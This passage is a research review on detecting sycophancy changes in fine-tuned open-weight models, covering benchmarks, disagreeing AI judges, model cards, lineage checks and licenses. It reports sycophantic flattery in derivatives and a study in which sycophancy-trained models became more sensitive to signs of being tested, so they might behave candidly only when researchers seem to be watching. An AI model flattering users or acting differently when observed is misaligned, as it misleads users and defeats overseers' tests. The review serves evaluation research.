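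These tests don't all measure one underlying trait. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 among the four parts of Syco-bench, the collection that includes "picking sides". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares three model families at different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, models in all three gave up correct answers less often than their base models did, but they validated users much more. A fine-tuner who published only the first result could describe the training as a fix for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also recalculates some scores because base models gave malformed replies, which badly damaged derivatives could do too.

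### Questionnaires, internal readings and leaderboards

Asking a model to describe its own personality is easy, but a tester learns little about flattery from the answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that every model rated itself low on deference, with average scores from 1.01 to 1.98, while scores for some other traits exceeded 4. In a closer comparison of nine models, self-descriptions matched human ratings only on verbosity.

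A questionnaire might still detect a *change* even if its absolute scores were wrong, but the evidence for this is poor for sycophancy. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.07 between self-reported and actual sycophancy across experimental conditions, compared with 0.53 for honesty. The conditions changed sycophantic behavior about eight times as much as they changed the self-reports. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behavior poorly even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that small and medium-sized models' self-reports matched their behavior about as often as they would by chance.

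This also weakens some of the evidence on agreeable characters. Shah and colleagues measured agreeableness with a questionnaire, so the correlation they found is between a model's answers about a character and the character's behavior.

Internal readings, such as the persona vectors described earlier, have the opposite weakness. They detect small changes but don't always show which trait has changed. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on correct medical advice, the power-seeking reading shifted. Replacing all the correct advice with harmful advice shifted it further, but only by about half as much. Yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse. Two training runs on the same data with different random choices could also differ by about 20% of the full shift. A change in the reading from a sycophancy vector is a good reason to test whether the model's behavior has changed, but it isn't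 enough to show that it has.

Community leaderboards have covered far more derivatives than any study of flattery. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in 2025, ranked thousands of open models, many of them fine-tunes and merges, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. If the original release is also listed, comparing its scores with a derivative's can reveal a loss of general ability. But the benchmarks give a model little opportunity to flatter anyone, and fine-tuners who want a high rank can train for them.

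### An audit of public fine-tunes

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They gathered 2,688 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by how well their model cards documented the training, and chose a varied group by hand. The main results cover derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Because they favored well-documented models and deliberately included some with their refusals removed, the averages don't describe a typical upload.

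Every model answered questions from 15 public benchmarks under the same system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Llama group averaged 4.9 points worse than Meta's chat model on safety and 9.5 points worse on general ability. The table shows the change for each model, where negative numbers mean worse results.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pretrained base model | −17.5 | −13.5 |
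| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | −14.2 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | −5.4 |

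The first row is an odd inclusion because it is the base model from before Meta's post-training, not a fine-tuned version of the chat model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points on safety and 9.0 on general ability. The average loss on a separate score for resisting requests to help with cyberattacks changes more, falling from 4.8 points to 0.6.

A model's purpose was a poor predictor of its safety score. Aegis, which was trained on content-safety data, lost more than 14 points, while the model edited to remove refusals lost about 2. The four fine-tunes of Qwen varied even more, from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better, with an average improvement of 0.7 points. They also refused harmless requests much more often, scoring 20 points worse on that measure.

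General ability fell on average in every group. The average drop was 13.4 points among four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and 8.5 points among four of Qwen3.5-27B. Part of the drop may come from giving every model the same system prompt instead of the setup its maker intended. Meta's small chat model scored only 16.9 out of 100 to begin with, so Han and Takahashi treat general ability as a weak measure for the smallest models. ReAligned, one of the four Qwen3.5-27B derivatives, was designed to reduce political censorship. It averaged 0.3 points higher than the original across the four areas, which suggests that the change did little overall damage.

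None of the 15 benchmarks tested flattery or candor, but the audit shows that comparing public derivatives with their original releases is practical, and that an average can hide large changes in opposite directions.

### When the judges disagree

Three language models judged the answers in this audit, and the majority verdict counted. Han and Takahashi applied a patch, a small change to the weights meant to restore safety, and collected 275,966 answers from the patched models. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of them. Nearly all the questions for the judges had two possible verdicts, such as "refusal" or "accept", and three judges choosing between two verdicts by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time.

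Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. In a sample check, a fourth model's judgments matched the majority on 95% of general-knowledge answers but only about 53% of answers to one set of cybersecurity requests.

Changing the judge could reverse a result. By majority vote, the patch made the Llama derivatives 8.5 points safer. They gained 12.1 points when scored by the Qwen judge alone, but lost 0.1 when scored by either the Llama or the Gemma judge alone. The Qwen derivatives gained 3.5 points by majority vote but lost 22 when scored by the Gemma judge alone. The single-judge figures leave out a few models and measure the effect of the patch, not the original damage from fine-tuning. But the same three judges also produced the scores in the table above.

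Kaplan is more optimistic about AI judges. His judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, and it agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. He argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change. The reversals in the audit show that the biases may not cancel out, since each judge there also rated both versions.

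Flattery may be particularly hard to measure. If fine-tuning makes a model's wording warmer, an AI judge biased toward warm wording could also rate the derivative as more honest. A tester can reduce this risk by using questions with definite answers where possible. For advice, people should label a sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one, and a second AI judge from another model family should score the rest. If the two AI judges disagree about the direction of the shift, the result is inconclusive.

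### Could a flattering model recognize the test?

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it does with real users, and training for sycophancy may make it better at recognizing tests. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on sycophantic answers. They also trained the models on invented documents that associated adding data type labels to Python code with being tested.

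The models then wrote code in response to 100 prompts. Half included text in the style of an AI researcher, with citations and technical vocabulary, and half sounded like an ordinary user. A score measured how reliably the coding habit appeared with the researcher-style prompts and not with the others. Sycophancy training raised this score in gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen models (p = 0.016, 0.012 and 0.037). The increase in gpt-oss-20b was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

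The experiment shows that the models became more sensitive to signs that they were being tested, but not that they then concealed their flattery. Baek and colleagues saw little increase in other bad behavior after the training. Still, a derivative that has become more sycophantic might respond candidly when a researcher seems to want candor, and a paired test would then understate the change. Pairing can't correct this because only the derivative has become more sycophantic.

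Kaplan checked whether his questions' resemblance to a test affected his results. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for resemblance, but those that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others. This is mildly reassuring, though he did not train his models to be sycophantic. As a simple precaution, a tester can write each question twice, once as a test question and once as a real user would. If the derivative flatters more in the second version, the tester should give that version more weight.

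### Who would run the tests, and who would pay?

Generating the answers is fairly cheap. Asking two models five versions of each of 340 questions takes 3,400 conversations. For models with eight billion weights, one data-center graphics processor can run these in well under a day. Writing good questions and paying people to check the scoring of advice would probably cost more.

The fine-tuner is well placed to run the comparison because they have both versions and know what the training was for, though a hobbyist who gives a model away has little reason to spend time looking for faults in it. A deployer has revenue to fund the testing and knows the final system prompt and reasoning setting. But it may profit from the flattery it would be testing for, so its customers might trust the result more if it paid an outside tester.

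A platform such as Hugging Face could focus on the few models that account for nearly all downloads, though it would miss a rarely downloaded model behind a popular app. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service could have an automated auditor question both the original and fine-tuned models before anyone deploys the new one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes this kind of check for harmful fine-tuning.

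The original developer can't test derivatives it doesn't know about, but it could make testing them much easier by publishing a standard test set with each release. The set would include the questions in all their versions, the system prompt and settings, the scoring program, and the release's answer to every question. A fine-tuner could then run one model instead of two and still calculate a paired difference. Running the release again would be safer because servers differ, and the fine-tuner could compare the new answers with the published ones to check that the test was set up correctly.

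A shared set would also make derivatives comparable. At present, one fine-tuner might report changed answers to trivia questions and another might report changes in the tone of advice, and nobody could say which model had changed more.

If the developer publishes the test questions, fine-tuners can train on them. To detect this, the developer could also give an independent tester a similar, unpublished set to try on the most widely used derivatives. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would suggest that it had been trained on the published questions.

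The developer might also choose questions on which its own model does well. Questions that the release always handles well are poor for measuring a shift, because the derivative could become much easier to sway before it got any of them wrong. A useful set would include many questions on which the release sometimes gives in to the user, so publishing it would show users where the original model already flatters them.

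## What do model cards disclose about these changes, and what should they add?

Nobody seems to have counted how many model cards report on flattery or candor, but simpler disclosures are often missing. In one collection of 2,688 derivatives, an AI judge found that only 362 cards identified the training data. A short entry with six items would give a deployer most of what it needs to know about a derivative's traits, and a fine-tuner could write everything except the test results in a few minutes.

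### The original model card

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a document of a page or two, called a model card, with every trained model. The card had nine parts: the model's details, its intended use, the factors that affect its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and gender so that prospective users could see which groups the program worked badly for.

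The smile detector used as an example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" had one maker and one purpose. A fine-tuned model also has a parent model, which someone else usually trained, and none of the nine sections in the paper's model card template is about that parent.

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where a model card is the text file on a model's page, with machine-readable tags at the top. Chae, Kim and colleagues note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) that the platform's standard template makes the sections on bias, risks and limitations optional, and that developers often neglect them.

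### What derivatives' cards contain

About two-thirds of the 1.86 million models in the snapshot by Laufer and colleagues had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards carried a notice that software had generated them. Training software can fill in the settings it used, but it has no record of what personality the fine-tuner wanted or whether the model now flatters people.

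The most detailed count comes from Han and Takahashi, who collected fine-tunes and adapters in January 2026 to find candidates for their safety audit. They first kept only the cards that matched a list of terms about fine-tuning and safety, such as "lora", "dpo" and "refusal". Then they used Llama 3.1 8B to answer four yes-or-no questions about each remaining card. They later did the same for derivatives of two larger models.

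| | Four small models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives collected | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Cards left after the filter | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Card describes the task | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Card describes the training method | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Card identifies the training data | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Card mentions safety aims or measures | 147 | 324 | 12 |

For the small models, the 362 cards that identify the data make up 13% of all the derivatives but 28% of the cards that the judge read. The judge never saw the 1,390 derivatives that the filter dropped, and some of their cards may identify the data too. Cards without any of the filter's terms are probably less detailed than the rest, so the true share is likely between the two figures if the judge made few mistakes. Only 65 cards got a yes on all four questions. The uploaders in the sample were also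 more careful than some, since the researchers could find only models whose uploaders had tagged the parent.

A safety note in a model card isn't necessarily reassuring. In their list of models chosen for the audit, Han and Takahashi count a maker's announcement that it removed a model's refusals as a safety note. The notes were also a poor guide to test results. The card for Vikhr-Instruct has no safety note, yet the model scored 6 points higher on safety than Meta's chat model.

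Popular models look better documented. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and all but two had a card. They report safety-specific fields in 75.2% of the 500. That figure is probably too high, because they identified safety information by searching for keywords, some of them very broad. The word "capabilities" counts toward two categories: information security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count as covering both. These were the two categories they found most often, in 288 and 256 models. The keyword list includes "hallucinate" and "anthropomorphize" but has no term for sycophancy or flattery.

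The amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended mostly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few. This matters because Qwen's models have so many derivatives, and a fine-tuner who starts from a thinly documented model has little documentation to pass on.

### How information gets lost or attached to the wrong model

Even large developers drop information from their documentation between releases. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. They compared 24 of the releases with their predecessors and found that the newer ones had lost 38 disclosures and gained 28. They counted older documentation toward a release only if the developer had stated that it still applied.

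The same rule would suit derivative models. If a hobbyist copies Meta's card onto a companion model, the card's safety results describe Meta's model, and a reader can't tell which of them still hold for the companion model.

Judging a model by its card alone can underestimate what its developer has disclosed. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) scored how well the makers of 26 code-writing models had documented matters such as consent, licensing, wages and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the cards alone, and 2.82 when the scoring included the technical papers and other documents the cards referred to. But those references sometimes led to evidence about a different model or version. A hobbyist's derivative is also less likely to have its own technical paper, so any paper a reader finds will often describe the parent model.

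### The safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a longer document, the *safety card*, for open-weight models. Most of the card's questions are about the model's origin, the source of its alignment (the training that shaped its values and refusals), and its observed behavior.

In the section on origin, a developer would name the base model and its exact version, and give the method if the model is a merge. The developer would also name any model that contributed no weights but wrote training examples, supplied preferred replies or scored answers, and would mark what it may have influenced, such as knowledge, response style or refusals. A completed safety card would have listed the two Qwen models whose replies made OLMo-3 more sycophantic.

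In the template's alignment section, the developer lists each post-training stage and marks whether the feedback came from people or from AI. The behavior section replaces warnings such as "may generate harmful content" with specific observations. The sample answer for direct harmful requests is that the model refuses 95% of them. Other rows cover role-play, requests that escalate over several turns, medical advice and self-harm. The developer can also record the number of test questions, the judge and the date.

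There is no row for sycophancy. The closest items are tick boxes for correcting medical misinformation and for responding supportively to people in crisis. A fine-tuner could truthfully tick the second box for a model that comforts a distressed user and then agrees with her mistake. The comparison with the base model is also a tick box, so a reader would learn that somebody had made the comparison but not how large the change was.

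To judge a model's behavioral traits, readers need to know both its origin and its test results. Chae and colleagues make benchmark results optional because they consider origin more informative, a ranking that is hard to defend for traits. Knowing where OLMo-3's preference data came from would give someone a reason to test for sycophancy, but only the test would show how large the increase was.

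The template is more convincing on derivative models. Its results apply to only one release, and whoever changes the model should update or replace the card instead of copying it. After any fine-tuning, however minor, the fine-tuner should at least spot-check the most important scenarios.

### Six items on traits

The full safety card is several pages long, which is a lot to ask of someone who gives models away. A much shorter entry on traits could fit into an ordinary model card.

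**Parent.** The fine-tuner names the exact version they started from, including the file revision, and the original release if that is a different model. For example, a hobbyist who started from someone else's quantized copy should name both that copy and the developer's model.

The entry should name the dataset and identify who or what wrote the replies. Describing the content of OLMo-3's dataset would not have raised suspicion, but naming the two Qwen models that wrote the replies might have.

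Model cards should state the model's **intended persona**. One sentence is enough, such as "an affectionate companion" or "none, this is a coding model". This lets readers tell intended changes from side effects and suggests which tests matter.

**Paired test results.** The entry gives scores for the derivative and the original release on the same questions, with the number of questions, the margin of error and the refusals.

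**System prompt and settings.** A system prompt can change a model's replies more than the training did, as happened with Mistral in the study of trained values. A score reported without its system prompt could therefore describe behavior that no user will see. The same is true of a score reported without saying whether the model reasoned before answering.

Model cards should state which behaviors the fine-tuner did not test. A sentence such as "I ran no tests for flattery" is enough, and it prevents readers from assuming that a model with a good refusal score has no other behavioral problems.

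### A worked entry for the warm Llama-70B

The journal article and preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues give enough detail about the warmth experiment to fill in most of an entry for one of its models. The table draws on both.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent | Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct; file revision not given |
| Data and its source | 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, from the public dataset ShareGPT Vicuna Unfiltered; GPT-4o rewrote every reply |
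| Training method | LoRA adapter of rank 8, two passes through the data |
| Intended persona | The user's closest and most supportive friend, with all facts unchanged |
| System prompt and settings | No system prompt reported for the main tests; temperature 0.8; replies of up to 300 tokens |
| Not tested | Long conversations, facts the user did not ask about, quantized copies, the warm model with a companion prompt added |

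The paired results need a separate table. They come from the preprint because the journal article shows this model's results only in charts. A few of the preprint's totals differ slightly from the final ones.

| Test | Original | Warm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, plain question | 21.5% | 26.3% | +4.8 |
| Wrong answers, user states a false belief | 28.2% | 32.7% | +4.5 |
| Wrong answers, user is sad | 21.4% | 32.9% | +11.5 |
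| Wrong answers, user is sad and states a false belief | 28.1% | 38.3% | +10.2 |
| Refusals in 14,000 medical prompts | 633 | 50 | −583 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 83.4% | 83.3% | −0.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.3% | 88.9% | −0.4 |
| Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | 95.4% | 93.5% | −1.9 |

A card with only the last three rows would make the warm model look almost identical to Meta's. A deployer can act on the first four, which show that the warm model makes more mistakes in general and that the increase is more than twice as large when the user is sad. A false belief alone doesn't widen the gap, so describing the model simply as more sycophantic would be misleading on this evidence. A company building a homework helper might accept these figures, but the startup with the companion app probably shouldn't, because its users are often lonely or upset.

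The entry also has gaps, even though it draws on a paper in *Nature*. It doesn't give the file revision, so readers can't be certain which copy of Meta's model the researchers used. The preprint gives margins of error for the last three rows but not for the wrong answers, although anyone could calculate the missing margins from the detailed results, which are public. Ibrahim and colleagues cut long conversations to 10 turns according to the preprint, but to 20 according to the journal article. The difference may not matter, but a single entry attached to the weights could settle discrepancies like this.

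### Would hobbyists fill it in honestly?

The obvious objection to adding disclosures is that they take time to write, and many model card writers are unpaid. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research that found compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often inform nobody while burdening the people who write them. They answer that those documents are for consumers, whereas model cards have technically skilled readers. That is a fair point about readers, but it doesn't reduce the work of writing a card.

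The short entry is a better answer because five of its six items require no computing, and the sixth can be a statement that there are no results. Some hobbyists already do more. The person who trained the Bubba adapter published before-and-after scores, and the notes for a later version disclose weaknesses in both the test and the model. The part that requires the most computing could be reserved for the small fraction of models that account for nearly all downloads.

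A harder problem is that fine-tuners can choose flattering tests. If training makes a model hold on to correct answers but also validate users more, someone could publish only the first result without lying. Chae and colleagues suggest that selective disclosure becomes harder if the card, the use policy and the license all have to agree. But one person may write or choose all three, and the documents can agree while omitting the same information.

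Open weights offer a stronger safeguard because anyone can download both models and repeat the test, provided the entry includes the questions, the system prompt and the settings. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model once its provider has replaced it. The list of what the fine-tuner did not test also helps. A fine-tuner who measured the rise in validation and hides it must either falsely list advice as untested or leave it off the list, which lets readers ask for the result.

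### Checking the parent

The entry is of little use if the parent is missing or wrong. Uploaders can leave out the tag that identifies the parent, copy it from another model, or choose the wrong version from a family of similarly named models. Naming the wrong version can change who seems responsible for a trait.

Aegis, a fine-tune trained on content-safety data, seems to be an example. In Han and Takahashi's audit, it scored far lower on safety than Meta's chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers also measured how far the weights in one layer had moved from the chat model's, as a percentage of the weights' overall size.

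| Model | Distance from Meta's chat model | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's pretrained base model | 18.3% | −17.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 18.3% | −14.2 | −12.5 |
| code-instruct | 18.3% | −3.1 | −12.4 |
| The other five fine-tunes | 0.9% to 3.8% | −5.7 to +6.2 | −12.0 to −1.9 |

Aegis and code-instruct are exactly as far from the chat model as the pretrained base model is. The most likely explanation is that their makers started from the base model and changed it only slightly. The researchers searched for derivatives of both versions, so they could easily have included models built from the base model.

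If the explanation is right, neither fine-tuner damaged Meta's safety training, because both started from the base model, which never had it. Both would have improved safety, since Aegis is 3.3 points safer than the base model and code-instruct is 14.4 points safer, yet the comparison with the chat model makes them look careless. The existing measurements don't prove the explanation, because two models can be equally far from a third without being close to each other. Measuring the distance between Aegis and the base model directly would settle the question, and anyone can do that because both are public.

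The same method can be used to check lineage more generally. A tester compares a derivative's weights with those of every candidate of the same size and shape, and the closest candidate is probably its parent or another close relative. Distance alone can't show which of two models came first. Upload dates help, and Laufer and colleagues cite research finding that models higher up a family tree tend to have larger weights.

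Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison of weights by consistently shuffling the internal units in each layer, which makes the weights look unrelated but leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The tester would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights. Merged models are also harder to trace because their weights may lie between those of several parents without being close to any of them.

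When the weights are private, as in a companion app, a tester can examine only the model's behavior. The tester can send the same few hundred prompts to the app, the suspected parent and several unrelated models. If the app's answers match the suspected parent's far more often than the unrelated models' answers do, the app's model and the suspected parent are probably related.

A model's sycophancy may help identify the model it was fine-tuned from. In Huang and Cai's study, Tülu-3's earlier checkpoint was much better than another company's model with the same base at predicting which questions Tülu-3 would give way on. That comparison involved one model, and researchers would need to repeat it on many more before using it to identify a parent. A deployer's system prompt could also obscure the pattern.

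None of these methods reliably reveals the influence of a model that only wrote training data, as the Qwen models did for OLMo-3. Readers depend on the developer to disclose that influence.

### If nobody reads the cards

People may download a model because it is popular and never look at its documentation. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. By that crude measure, good documentation doesn't seem to attract users. The app's customers are even less likely to see the card, since most of them don't know which model they are talking to.

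If customers complain that the companion app encourages reckless decisions, an investigator can use the parent, data and paired results listed in the entry to decide which link in the chain to test first. If entries use standard fields, software can read them too. A startup could have its download tool reject any model without paired results, or any model whose error rate with sad users rose by more than five points.

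### What repositories could require or generate

Hugging Face gains too many repositories to check by hand, but it could ask every uploader to name a parent model or choose "none" or "unknown". For an adapter, it could usually fill in the answer automatically, because the adapter's settings file normally includes the parent's name. For other derivatives, it could compare weights at upload to flag a missing or implausible parent. This would catch honest mistakes, such as choosing the chat version instead of the base model, within minutes.

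The platform could also show the original release's scores on each new derivative's page, under a label such as "measured on the parent, not on this model", until the fine-tuner supplied new ones. This would put the advice in the safety card into practice and let readers see when a test is missing, without extra work for the hobbyist.

Chae and colleagues suggest further measures, including badges and better visibility for well-documented models, digitally signed cards, and asking people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading. They would also let platforms restrict or remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Signatures would show who published a card and whether anyone had changed it since, but not whether its contents were true.

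Badges could do harm if they rewarded model cards for having completed fields, because AI agents already create some of the new repositories and can fill in any form fluently. A badge would be more useful if it required results that someone else had reproduced.

Automatically generated documentation has a similar weakness. Some tools compile an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components and data that went into a model. Xu and colleagues describe one that found the technical paper for an OLMo-2 model but reported the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Paired results would get lost in the same way if fine-tuners described them only in the text of a card, so the results need their own fields.

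Under the strictest option, a repository could require paired results once a derivative passed, say, 10,000 downloads a month, and run the test itself if the fine-tuner couldn't afford to. Few models would reach that threshold. The rule would still not cover the startup's companion model if the startup downloaded the quantized copy once and served it to a million people from its own machines. Only the startup would know how many people the model reached, and the repository would have no way to make it publish anything.

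## Do licenses and use policies bind the fine-tuner?

A license can govern the startup's private copy of a model, which a repository can't, because the license's conditions apply wherever someone uses the weights. But most fine-tuners have few conditions to meet, because Apache 2.0 and MIT, the most common licenses for open-weight models, don't forbid any uses. Meta's license for Llama 4 forbids some uses, including deliberate deception, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that flatters people because its maker never checked for flattery. It is also doubtful that a developer could enforce such a ban against someone who got the model third-hand.

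Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had permissive licenses, which let people do almost anything with a model. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy (a developer's list of forbidden uses), and 15% stated no license. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their model cards nor their licenses mention it. Counting those models would nearly double the share with a use policy.

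### What the licenses require of a derivative

Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), and some of their makers have begun to charge large companies. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax M3 now have conditions of this kind. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Other companies can still fine-tune K3 and use it commercially.

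These new conditions concern money, not behavior, and mostly apply to the largest models. Qwen3.8-27B still has an Apache 2.0 license and GLM-5.3-Flash an MIT license, although DeepSeek also uses MIT for its large V4-Pro. Meta's licenses also differ by model size. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, followed in October under a new Muse Model License. Meta describes its commercial terms as "limited" and says that many developers can use the model for free (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Hobbyists can afford to fine-tune only small models, so the releases most likely to end up in a companion app often have the fewest conditions.

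The table compares the permissive licenses with older custom ones. OpenRAIL-M is a "responsible AI license" adapted from the BLOOM language model's license. DeepSeek used a similar agreement for some of its earlier models.

| License | Terms to pass on | Naming the parent | Stating changes | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright and license notice | Only through that notice | Not required | None |
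| Apache 2.0 | The license and existing notices | Only through those notices | A notice in each changed file | None |
| Llama 4 | The agreement and a notice that names Llama 4 | "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, and "Built with Llama" on a website or in the product | Not required | Those in Meta's use policy |
| OpenRAIL-M and DeepSeek's earlier agreement | The license, with at least the same use restrictions | Only through existing notices | A notice in each changed file | A list within the license |

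None of these licenses requires a fine-tuner to say how the model's behavior changed. Under Apache 2.0, a note that the files were changed is enough. The name of a Llama derivative has to start with "Llama", but a reader can't tell from that prefix which Llama model it came from or who else fine-tuned the model in between.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name, even if the model shares none of Llama's weights. The rule therefore covers an influence that family trees miss. If Alibaba had used such a clause for the Qwen models that generated OLMo-3's preference data, Ai2 would have had to put "Qwen" at the start of OLMo-3's name. Llama 3's license had banned using the model to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, according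 to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024).

Some fine-tuners have no license. Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the European Union. They may use a product that contains such a model, but may not fine-tune the model themselves.

### Does any clause cover flattery?

Suppose the hobbyist with the role-play dialogues had started from Llama 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids using the model to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", with examples such as fraud, disinformation, impersonation and fake reviews. The hobbyist made a flattering character by accident, so the deception was not intentional. But another of the policy's examples bars deployers from representing the model's outputs as human-generated, which could rule out a companion app character who insists she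 is a real person.

The policy also requires fine-tuners to tell end users about "any known dangers of your AI system". This clause comes closest to requiring disclosure of a trait shift, but it covers only dangers the fine-tuner knows about. Someone who had tested the warm Llama-70B would know that it makes many more errors with sad users, and might have to say so. The clause therefore gives fine-tuners a reason not to test, since without results they would have nothing to disclose.

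Extreme cases may fall under a different ban on uses that promote or assist activities that risk death or bodily harm. This ban might cover the models in Roe and colleagues' experiments that praised users for stopping their medication, but it would not cover a model that praises a faulty bakery budget.

OpenRAIL-M and DeepSeek's earlier agreement address emotional manipulation more closely. Both forbid exploiting the vulnerabilities of a particular group, such as people of a certain age or with certain mental characteristics, to distort a person's behavior in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A companion app that used flattery to keep lonely teenagers from logging off might break that rule. Ordinary sycophancy toward a typical adult probably wouldn't, since it targets no group and the harm is hard to predict.

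### Copyright, contract and the third-hand model

A developer who wants to enforce a use policy can try copyright or contract law. Copyright can bind more people because it doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source software license can infringe copyright.

A developer can use copyright to enforce a license's conditions only if copyright protects the model's weights. Otherwise, people don't need the developer's permission to copy or change them. No court has settled whether the weights are protected. US copyright requires a human author, and a training program computes the weights automatically. Chae and colleagues, who cite the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, think protection is unlikely.

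A license can be enforced as a contract even without copyright, but only if the fine-tuner agreed to it. A person who clicks "I Accept" before downloading Llama 4 has clearly agreed to Meta's terms. The license also counts "using or distributing any portion" of the model as agreement, but Meta would have a weaker case against someone who never clicked. American courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, the court refused to hold a customer to terms behind a link at the bottom of the page.

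The second hobbyist in the imaginary chain downloaded the fine-tune, not the original release. If the fine-tune's page never mentioned Meta's terms, this hobbyist can plausibly say they never agreed to them. The startup, two steps further on, can say so even more plausibly. A use policy is therefore weakest against the people furthest from the developer, who may have the most users.

A use policy that accompanies an open-source license can also conflict with that license. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and change a model, and its conditions for redistribution do not include a ban on certain uses. Chae and colleagues therefore argue that Apache 2.0 often overrides a separate policy such as Alibaba's. They mistakenly cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 for the point that nobody has to accept the license. As their own copy of the text shows, that section covers extra warranties that a redistributor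 chooses to offer. This error does not remove the conflict between the license's broad permission and a separate ban.

Even a binding policy is of little use to a developer who can't see violations. Meta asks people to report them by email. It can terminate the license of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model, but Meta has no way to check that they did. Companies that host models don't necessarily check for violations either. Databricks, for instance, tells its customers that they are responsible for complying with model licenses and use policies. Large, visible deployers have the most reason to worry about enforcement because a developer can find them and they have money to lose.

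### How restrictions disappear along a lineage

Laufer and colleagues compared the license tags of 320,065 pairs of parent models and derivatives on Hugging Face. The tags differed in about 48,000 pairs (15%). The researchers then ordered 20 common licenses to best fit the direction of these changes. The Gemma license and several Llama licenses came near the beginning. The licenses near the end were mostly permissive or copyleft (copyleft licenses require derivatives to keep the same license). About 84% of the changes were from an earlier license in this order to a later one.

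Some of the changes plainly loosen the terms, although the order is an imperfect scale of strictness, since MIT comes before the Llama 3.3 license. The Gemma license that Laufer and colleagues quote forbids sexual chatbots and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a derivative's license tag differed from Gemma's, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those terms. Other uploaders labeled their versions of noncommercial models MIT, which allows people to sell them.

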